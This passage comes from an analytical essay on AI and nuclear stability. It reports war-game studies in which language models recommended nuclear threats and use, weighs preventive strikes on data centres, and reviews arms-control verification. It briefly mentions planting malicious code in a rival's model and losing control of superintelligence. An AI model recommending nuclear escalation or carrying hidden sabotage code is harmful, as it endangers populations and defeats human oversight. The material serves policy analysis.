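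In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of ERNIE's answers to 23% of GLM's. The average was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Weaker nuclear powers may have more reason to make such threats, so this difference is not necessarily a bias. Adding sentences about survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect, significantly raising the rate for three of the eight models.

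The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An adviser who asked such a model once could not tell whether it would recommend the same thing again. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

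The two studies seem to differ sharply on how readily AI uses nuclear weapons, partly because each of Payne's games involved many decisions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and the two models together made about 31 decisions in each. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rules of the game and the momentum of a conflict that has already escalated could account for much of the rest of the difference.

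Simulations like these help researchers compare models and find which details change their answers. They cannot show how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, because there is no record of such crises to compare them with. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have been more restrained or more consistent. A military would also give its model different instructions and secret information, and officers could reject its advice. Newer models may also behave differently.

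### AI in nuclear command in 2026

No nuclear state is publicly known to let AI decide whether to launch, and seven of the nine have said in some form that people will keep control. But AI is entering the systems that inform the decision. American warning radars already detect and track possible missiles semi-automatically, with people interpreting the results. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in 2026 for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that in August Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, listed AI among the technologies the Pentagon is adopting.

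Observers seem to disagree about how quickly militaries are adding AI to nuclear command and control. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so. Scharre and Depp think the Pentagon gives it low priority, although they add that work continues on using AI to protect the command network from hackers. Both accounts could be right about the United States if the Pentagon is adding AI quickly in general but putting little of that effort into nuclear systems. Much less is public about Russia and China.

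Chris McGuire, a former American official, proposed a pledge in 2021 not to use AI for nuclear decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he argues that AI should be used throughout nuclear command and control, including in warning systems, so long as the president alone decides whether to launch. Better warning could prevent a false alarm like the one in 1983, so his position is sensible, though incomplete.

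But when a leader has only ten minutes, software meant to inform a decision can come close to making it. If the software has already combined the sensor data, estimated the chance of an attack and drawn up a short list of responses, the leader may have little to do except choose from the list. Petrov could doubt the satellites partly because he could check their warning against the radars. To make the same check, officers using a combined system would need to see each sensor's report separately and have enough time to compare them.

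## Could the race for advanced AI provoke an attack?

If leaders in Beijing or Washington believed that the other country's AI would soon give it overwhelming power, they might launch a preventive attack on its data centres, or on the country itself. This could happen even if both sides' nuclear forces were safe and their leaders had plenty of time to think.

### Why promises of restraint fail

War is so wasteful that a rising state should be able to avoid it by promising its rival a decent share of whatever they dispute. Fearon's 1995 article and Powell's later work explain why this may fail. Once the rising state is stronger, it can take back what it gave, and no court or police force will stop it. The declining state can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

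Fearon's model shows when the problem leads to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 unit a year, and a unit next year is worth *δ* units now. Holding it for ever is then worth 1/(1 − *δ*). A war would settle the dispute permanently. If the declining state would win with probability *p*, at a cost of *c*, fighting is worth

*W* = *p*/(1 − *δ*) − *c*

Call this value *W*₁ if the state fights this year and *W*₂ if it fights next year. If the state waits, the most it can receive this year is the whole unit. From next year, its stronger rival needs to offer it only as much as it could get by fighting, which is *W*₂ (or nothing, if *W*₂ is negative). The declining state therefore attacks now if

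*W*₁ > 1 + *δW*₂

The table compares a slow shift of power with a fast one, with *δ* at 0.9 and *c* at 2.

| | Slow shift | Fast shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning this year | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of winning next year | 57% | 30% |
| Value of fighting this year | 4 | 4 |
| Value of fighting next year | 3.7 | 1 |
| Most the state can get by waiting | 4.33 | 1.9 |
| Outcome | Peace is possible | War |

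In the slow case, the declining state's chance of winning could fall for ten years, also reaching 30%, without ever giving that state a reason to fight. Each year the rising state could make up for the coming loss by conceding a larger share, starting with about two-thirds of a unit. In the fast case it would have to hand over 3.1 units in one year, but only one unit exists. With these figures, war becomes unavoidable if the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than about 7 percentage points in a year.

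The state would not attack if war would do it enough harm. If it lost 6 units in the fighting instead of 2, it would gain nothing by attacking, even if it expected to lose everything next year. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage preventive war. But leaders might hope that a strike on a few data centres would stop the shift of power without starting a war on that scale.

### What leaders would have to believe

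Political scientists usually apply this theory to slow changes, such as one country's economy outgrowing another's. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Their framework has four variables:

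- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well force could prevent it
- how much using force would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, or that it will make extreme demands once it is stronger.

According to an analysis quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the risk of an attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

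An invented example shows how much the decision to attack depends on these beliefs. Suppose a government would lose 100 units if a rival came to dominate it. It sees a 30% chance that the rival's AI project will make domination possible, a 50% chance that the rival would then dominate it, and a 50% chance that a strike would prevent this. The strike would avert an expected loss of 7.5 units. If it also has a 10% chance of starting a war in which the government would lose 100 units, the expected loss from war is 10 units, so the government holds back. If the government raises its first two estimates to 80%, the strike would avert an expected loss of 32 units, so the government attacks, even though the rival's AI may be exactly the same.

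Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks people who advise governments face an awkward choice. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but it could also persuade them that they have to attack.

Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. One reason, the example suggests, is that several alarming beliefs have to be true together before an attack looks worthwhile. Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The state that is behind has more to fear, but it would have to attack a stronger opponent because of a forecast. A state that already had AGI would know roughly what the technology could do and might expect it to help an attack succeed.

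Spreading computing across protected sites with spare capacity would make an attack less likely to succeed, and so less tempting. But the transition could be dangerous, because a government that learned its rival's main data centres would be underground in two years might attack before then, much as a hacker may use secret access before the victim closes it.

### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

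In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Suppose one country tried to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If it succeeded, it might dominate every other country, or it might lose control of the AI and put everyone in danger. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project by corrupting the AI's training, sabotaging its power supply or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that no country would make an open bid for dominance if it knew this.

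They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers and that governments should strengthen it. A slower race would leave more time to make AI safe, and no country would end up with a monopoly.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives a rough probability for each. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the country that feels threatened.

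| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will restrain American AI. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to end in war. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they help to show where people disagree.

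The United States could try to avoid this by promising not to abuse its lead, but it would face the commitment problem. Delaney suggests that it could build the promise into the AI by training it never to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without this rule. If China could verify this, it would be a far stronger commitment than a treaty, though Delaney doubts that the United States would want to restrict itself so much.

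### How much a strike would delay

A threat to destroy a rival's AI project deters the rival only if the attack would set the project back a long time. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates this delay from forecasts of how quickly each country will add computing power and improve its software. By its estimate, destroying even 90% of a country's present AI computing power would cause little delay, because on current trends each year's new chips provide more computing power than the previous year's.

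The maximum delay is nearly ten times as long if the attacker targets the factories that make and package the chips. But such attacks work best early, before anyone has clear evidence of how dangerous the AI will be. By the time a government is frightened enough to attack, its rival may already have the chips it needs in its data centres. In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years, even if the attacker keeps destroying new data centres as they open.

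The victim's government could also nearly cancel the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip factories by giving the leading AI company nine-tenths of the surviving computing. After a weaker attack, the company might even end up with more computing than if there had been no attack.

These results depend on uncertain forecasts, including the assumption that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. Still, they weaken the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which can last indefinitely. An attacker that gained only two years would soon face the same choice again, against an angrier opponent with better-protected computers. The delay might be worthwhile if the attacker used it to catch up or negotiate, but the bombing would make negotiation harder.

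Supporters of the sabotage strategy reply that states have subtler options. Delaney notes that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. Either could make American officials reluctant to trust the model with military work. This might prevent the United States from turning its lead into military power, even with its chips intact.

Hiding an advanced AI project completely looks difficult for now. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that a rival could notice its enormous electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers. Spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A project that divided its work among many ordinary data centres would be harder to watch, and it would be harder still to know which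 of them to attack.

### Red lines and escalation

No single event, comparable to the launch of a nuclear missile, marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. The project's computing power grows month by month, and its software does a growing share of the research. The leading country could therefore advance in steps that are each too small to justify a war. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter, as Russian pilots must know that NATO might shoot them down even though no rule specifies exactly when. Delaney adds that attacks can start small, so that a few cyberattacks show what the attacker won't tolerate before anyone fires a missile.

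Small attacks may not be as clear a signal as this suggests. Criminals and foreign spies already hack AI companies, and an American official who found damaged software might not recognise it as a warning from Beijing, or might treat it as the start of a much larger attack.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the threat to bomb data centres isn't believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* puts the minimum at several dozen targets. Hitting that many would be more manageable but still a large attack on a nuclear power. China would find it especially hard, because American computing is spread over more sites and the Chinese military is less able to strike at long range.

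Mazarr's deeper criticism is that the proposal reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, because each side would stand ready to strike first based on uncertain intelligence about the other's progress. A country that expects its rival to attack will also want to hurry, since superintelligence might help it block the attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a similar case in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* when the proposal first appeared, and Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

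Data centres are valuable, exposed and impossible to move, much like bombers parked on an open airfield. They are less dangerous to leave exposed in one respect, because bombing an airfield destroys the aircraft that would have retaliated, whereas bombing a data centre leaves the victim's missiles intact. The victim can then fire those missiles at the attacker's data centres, so a country with a large AI industry of its own has a good reason not to attack first. Russia has less to lose, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

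An attacker may misjudge what its rival will tolerate. AI Frontiers suggests that Chinese leaders might expect a limited conventional attack, or even a small nuclear one, to stop an American project without provoking full-scale nuclear retaliation. Such an attack would be very risky because it would rely on the United States showing restraint after the bombing of its most important industry.

### Whether AI would bring such power

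All these arguments assume that leaders see AI as a route to dominance. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks there is a lot of "hype" about this, especially among people who work in AI. She argues that AI is a general-purpose technology whose effect on deterrence will depend on how armed forces use it. It may even help them hide their nuclear forces.

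Lonergan also doubts that states can deter one another from *developing* superintelligence. A government cannot make a clear threat against something it can neither describe nor detect. If everyone agrees that superintelligence would bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be strong enough. An armed force that acquires a powerful AI also still has to learn to use it. She expects states to have more success deterring particular uses of AI, just as they have sometimes deterred particular cyberattacks but failed to deter hacking in general. She accepts that a credible threat to power supplies, data centres and chips could influence a rival's decisions.

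Her essay deals mainly with the AI of 2025, and models have since become much better, most clearly at hacking. This weakens her doubts about the technology more than her point about adoption, because a better model does not by itself retrain an army or build a fleet. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, likewise argues that AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance. The country would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail.

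Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. In the model of preventive war, a shift in power this slow gives the declining state no reason to fight.

Mazarr may be right about the technology but wrong about the danger, because leaders act on what they expect. He accepts this, but he sees little sign that either government currently fears a sudden defeat. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China*, told a Congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than to achieve AGI. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Beijing's weaker focus on AGI makes an early Chinese attack less likely. It could also mean that Chinese leaders realise late and suddenly how far behind they are,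 which is more dangerous than realising it gradually.

### Three accounts of the race

Researchers disagree about where such a race leads because they start from different assumptions. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) treats the United States and China as players in a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma in which both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but both choose sabotage.

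This result follows from the assumption that a country would gain by sabotaging even a cooperative rival. That assumption is reasonable if governments care mainly about their relative power, but not if they care mostly about growth. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The finding about repeated play is surprising because players who expect to meet again usually cooperate more easily. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

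Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about shared dangers. Tan models the decision to deploy AGI, not the decision to attack. Suppose that deploying first is worth 10 units and coming second is worth nothing. Deployment by either country risks a catastrophe that would harm both equally, with an expected loss of 20 units each. The country that deploys first then expects −10 and the other −20, so each would rather be first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

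A worse catastrophe would not stop the race. If the expected loss is 200 units, the country that deploys first expects −190 and the other −200, so being first is still better by 10. Both countries suffer the same loss, so its size does not affect the comparison. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets larger. Smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

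The crucial assumption is that if one country waits, the other will deploy anyway. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the rival would wait too. With an expected loss of 20 units, waiting is worth −18 and deploying is worth −10, so deploying is still better. But with an expected loss of 200, waiting is worth −180 and deploying is worth −190, so waiting is better. If each country sees even a small chance that the other will wait, a large enough catastrophe can deter both.

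Tan has a similar disagreement with Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In their earlier RAND model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the countries in that model choose before the race starts, while those in his are already racing. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because a country can still slow down during a race, and its rival may notice.

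Tan's model leaves out sabotage. A country that was certain to come second would expect to lose 20 units, so it would prefer to lose 15 by launching an attack that reliably stopped both projects. So the assumptions that make the race seem impossible to stop from within also give the losing side a strong reason to stop it by force.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues, without a formal model, that a country that races may be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. It treats preventive attack as only one way such a war could start. Two governments could also each go to war expecting to win, because AI is hard to count and secret cyberattacks may already have weakened one side.

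They conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race. This depends on their judgement that China does not yet seem determined to build superintelligence first, and so might respond to American restraint with its own. If Chinese leaders would race whatever the United States did, restraint would only increase the risk that China overtakes it. The three accounts disagree more about whether a rival would respond to restraint than about the mathematics, and the evidence on China's aims somewhat favours Rendall and colleagues over Tan. That evidence could change quickly, and American talk of winning the race may help to change it.

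### Data centres as targets

Data centres became targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that Iranian missiles and drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Georgia Tech, a missile apparently fired by American or Israeli forces hit the data centre of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March. Iranian state media also claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April.

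These attacks make it harder to dismiss the bombing of data centres as unthinkable, and they show that a fairly weak military can reach them. But none of the attacks seems to have been meant to stop a country from developing advanced AI. The data centres provided ordinary computing services and were in countries without nuclear weapons. An attack on the American mainland or on China would be much more difficult and far more likely to start a larger war.

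Americans have also begun to discuss such attacks in public. In August 2026, CNAS urged the US government to run an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advised preparing to steal the technology if China developed it first, which would be a much safer way to catch up. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that attacks with missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. Despite the headline, Stokes was asking the government only to study a strike.

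*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in the state-run Global Times, did not dwell on that distinction. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that Stokes had worked in the White House and that one of the think-tank's founders had later helped run American policy on Asia, and warned that the idea might become official policy. A Chinese planner who took the warning seriously would have reason to move computing underground and list American data centres, and American analysts might then cite both as evidence of China's intentions.

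## Can states favour the stabilising uses of AI?

A government can usually make itself safer in several ways, some of which frighten its rivals less than others. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed what researchers now usually call differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. The order matters even if all the technologies arrive eventually. For example, a government that expected submarine detection to improve before concealment could fund concealment first, to shorten the period when submarines are easier to find. Advanced AI should make such choices easier to carry out, because AI that does many kinds of engineering could switch from sonar to secure radios much faster than a team of sonar engineers could.

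A technology can protect people and still be destabilising. In the earlier game of waiting and striking, a shield over one state's cities cut that state's threshold for attacking from 60% to about 21%. Suppose the state instead hides its missiles better, so that its rival would lose 90 units rather than 60 by striking first. The rival's threshold rises to 90%, while the state's own stays at 60% because hiding its missiles doesn't weaken the rival's missiles. Better concealment therefore makes a first strike less likely even if only one side has it, unless that side combines it with weapons that could disarm the rival.

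### Warning and communications

The United States has long relied on a few large satellites in very high orbits to detect missile launches. Fetter and Sankaran think that large constellations of small satellites in low orbits could replace them. Satellites have become much cheaper to build. Each satellite in Iridium, a 1990s communications network, cost about $50 million, while a Starlink satellite costs about $250,000. Such a constellation would be harder to blind, and AI could compare data from several satellites before anyone alerted the president.

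More accurate missile warning also benefits a state's rival, which is less likely to suffer an attack launched by mistake. In January 1995, Russian radar crews briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Five years later, the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where their officers would share warning data. Disputes over tax and legal liability held up the project, and the centre never opened.

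Better missile warning is more threatening to a rival when the state that has it also has interceptors, because satellites that detect a launch can help guide the interceptors. A government may also use the time gained to launch on warning instead of spending longer checking whether the alarm is real. Fetter and Sankaran point out that even satellites meant for routine military work can make a rival worry about its nuclear forces. A sensor that detects only hot rocket exhaust cannot find a parked launcher, so a state could reassure its rival by leaving cameras and radar off its warning satellites, though the rival would need some way to check this.

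Secure communications also calm both sides, since leaders who trust that their orders will get through have less reason to let officers fire on their own authority. AI could help by routing messages around damaged or jammed links. But a network that survives an attack could also help its owner coordinate a first strike, and if it carries orders to both nuclear and conventional forces, an enemy has a reason to attack it.

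Trinkunas and Lin favour hard-wired systems that are used only for warning and leave people to issue the alarm. They argue that such systems worked well throughout the Cold War. But they also describe how a bear at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms across the region during the Cuban missile crisis. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun, and an officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. Hard wiring keeps hackers out, but it did not prevent this error. Software that checked the alarm against reports from other bases might have caught it sooner.

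### Hiding missiles and repairing software

Decoys can be useful even if they sometimes fail, as long as the attacker cannot be sure that they have failed. Trinkunas and Lin compare this to the 2019 Hong Kong protests, where demonstrators dazzled surveillance cameras with hand-held lasers and defeated face recognition with masks and umbrellas. Missile crews might deceive a rival's satellites in similar ways.

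Concealing missiles makes a limit on their number harder to verify, but states can sometimes hide where missiles are and still let others count them. In 1979 Jimmy Carter approved a plan to shuffle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. A Soviet attacker would have needed at least 4,600 warheads to hit every shelter, or 23 for each missile. Openings in the shelter roofs would have let Soviet satellites check from time to time that there were only 200 missiles. Ronald Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. AI could help the side hiding missiles to plan movements that don't reveal their locations, or help the other side to find them by noticing that trucks carrying real missiles brake a little later than the others.

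Hidden missiles look more threatening if they are accurate enough to destroy silos. American submarines carry such missiles and can fire them from much closer to their targets than a silo in Montana could. Less accurate missiles would still deter an attack on American cities, but no recent president has given up the accuracy.

Trinkunas and Lin suggest removing the vulnerable weapons instead. If the United States gave up its silo-based missiles, it could wait for proof that nuclear weapons had landed before retaliating. This would relieve much of the time pressure on a president, but an attacker would have far fewer targets to destroy, mainly a handful of submarine and bomber bases and the submarines at sea. The proposal therefore depends heavily on submarines staying hidden.

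Software repairs are less reliably stabilising than concealment. A state that secured all its networks could hack its rival with little fear of being hacked in return, which might make it bolder. Securing only nuclear command and control is safer, because it mainly protects the ability to retaliate. States can also publish repairs and AI-written security proofs for open-source code, which protects a rival that uses the same code. However, attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, so users who are slow to install it are at greater risk until they do.

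### Watching without helping an attacker

AI could help states monitor agreements by searching satellite images for new silos, factories or bases. In 2021 American researchers found China's new silo fields, including the one at Hami, in commercial satellite images. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the company Planet has more than 150 satellites that together photograph the whole Earth every day. Any government can buy these images, so this kind of monitoring doesn't have to be limited to one side.

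The same pictures can help an attacker choose targets. This matters little for silos, whose locations states expect their rivals to know, but a great deal for mobile launchers. The 1991 START treaty addressed this by letting each side ask the other, a few times a year, to park the launchers from a chosen base in the open. Each side could then check whether the other had too many launchers without learning where they would be in a crisis. Images from AI-assisted monitoring could likewise be released a week late. Rivals could still count launchers, but the images would be nearly useless for targeting because a launcher could have driven hundreds of kilometres by then.

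### Whether new technology will restore the balance

Playing devil's advocate, Trinkunas and Lin suggest that new weapons, as well as deception and cheap satellites, may help restore stability. The weapons could let states achieve important military results without provoking a nuclear response. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has driven back the Russian fleet and bombed Russian oil facilities. If other countries conclude that drones can protect them, fewer may want a nuclear bomb.

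That last hope seems weak, since Ukraine's drones have not made Russia stop fighting. Ukraine also gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and other governments may well decide that this was its real mistake. A world with more conventional war and no nuclear war would be stable only in a narrow sense.

Trinkunas and Lin themselves give reasons for doubt. Leaders under pressure rely on mental shortcuts. States also have to choose their nuclear postures before anyone knows what the new weapons can do, which tempts them to adopt riskier postures as insurance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. One models a technology race in which investment in safety can also raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

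### What makes a weapon easy to limit

States can also agree to restrain the dangerous technologies, but this usually requires monitoring, which is hard to separate from spying. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to such agreements. Inspectors have to see enough to be confident that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat that state. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Iraq's experience shows why governments worry. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings.

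*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. If the technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine it more closely to detect cheating. If it is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, a close examination exposes many unrelated secrets. Missile silos are easy to limit because they have no civilian purpose and satellites can count them without exposing other secrets.

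AI is difficult on both counts. The Maven targeting system used Claude, which office workers also use, and one data centre can serve banks, hospitals and an air force. An inspector would have to study a military's software itself to learn whether it could choose targets without human approval, and might discover how to deceive it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts the problem of verifying AI systems with one that inspectors solved in the 1980s. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without opening the missile. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do, and researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

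States can avoid part of this difficulty by limiting the weapons that AI helps to build rather than the AI itself. A cap on interceptor satellites would work the same way whether people or software designed them. Such limits don't work for hacking tools or target-recognition software, which have no distinctive hardware to count.

### Two treaties that failed to last

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide missile defences. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two interceptor sites each, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Each country could verify the other's compliance by satellite because a national defence needed enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites detected one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle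 the radar.

The treaty ended because the United States withdrew, not because of cheating. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The treaty was based on a rivalry between two countries that could each destroy the other, and it offered little protection from anyone else.

START II, which George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, the weapons that made striking first rewarding in the earlier example. The US Senate approved it in 1996. Russia's parliament approved it only in 2000, on condition that the United States kept the ABM Treaty. START II never took effect, and Russia renounced it the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty became final. Interceptors gave Russia a reason to want more warheads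 on each missile. The United States later reduced its silo-based missiles to one warhead each even without the treaty, while Russia deployed new land-based missiles with several warheads.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The collapse of START II suggests that a future limit on one destabilising weapon would be fragile if it ignored the others. Russia or China would be unlikely to give up multiple-warhead missiles while the United States was building Golden Dome.

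### Promises to keep people in control

Governments have found it easier to make promises about AI than to limit weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that the wording of these promises varies a good deal. The table adds the most recent understanding, from November 2026.

| Date | Who made the promise | What people are to control |
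|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| February 2026 | India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| 2026 | Russia | Human judgement is to play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| November 2026 | United States and China, by an American official's account | "Any military decisions" |

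The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is much narrower than the 2022 promise. Under the 2024 wording, AI could detect an attack, estimate its size and draft the response, as long as a president then chose whether to fire. That arrangement might well break the 2022 promise, because software would have done most of the work of informing the president's decision. Trinkunas and Lin describe the 2024 statement as an agreement to exclude AI from nuclear command and control, but that goes far beyond its wording.

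The statement was still the first of its kind between the two countries, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), though it was unclear whether further talks would follow. Earlier talks had gone badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a May 2024 meeting in Geneva on military AI a "mismatch", because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

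The understanding of November 2026 is broader but vaguer. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Taken literally, the promise would rule out the automatic guns that already defend warships, so the two governments presumably mean something less strict.

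States may not agree on which uses to favour. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by terms such as "human control". Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not define it. An article in *Arms Control Today* proposes that nuclear states report regularly on their use of AI and discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use. A firebreak could prevent an accident even if rivals could not verify it, but proving that it existed would mean showing them part of the command network.

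Even unverifiable promises may be useful, because a state with secure submarines has little reason to break them. States that doubt their second-strike capability are the most tempted to automate, so they would probably be the first to break them.

### Rules for accidents

The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023. Horowitz counts sixty countries that have endorsed it, but it is not binding, and China and Russia have not joined. The final version dropped an early draft's commitment to human control of nuclear weapons.

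Horowitz also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. The older agreement required captains to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks on each other's ships. Both sides could see whether a captain obeyed, so no inspections were needed. Rules for uncrewed boats and aircraft could likewise specify how close they may come and what signals they must give, and neither side would need to know how the other's software works.

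Washington and Beijing took a step in this direction in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If a Chinese drone rammed an American ship, Beijing could use the channel to explain that the drone's software had failed. The United States might not believe this, since a malfunction is also a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack. Publicly agreed rules would help, because a long record of obeying them would make Beijing's explanation more credible.

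A larger gap, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, is that no agreement protects the systems that detect a nuclear attack and transmit orders. States could detect physical attacks on radars and satellites fairly easily, but a ban on hacking these systems would be much harder to enforce, because spies might enter them unnoticed.

### Chips that report on themselves

A more ambitious idea is to build monitoring into the chips that run AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with each AI chip. It could let a rival verify claims about how the chip is used. For example, it might confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. This would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because inspectors could check compliance without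 seeing the model or other secrets.

Both sides would first have to trust the processor. They could design it together, or each supply one of their own and have the device lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also need to oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and account for the many powerful chips that countries already own.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices. The chance of catching at least one of *n* tampered devices is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

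| Tampered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
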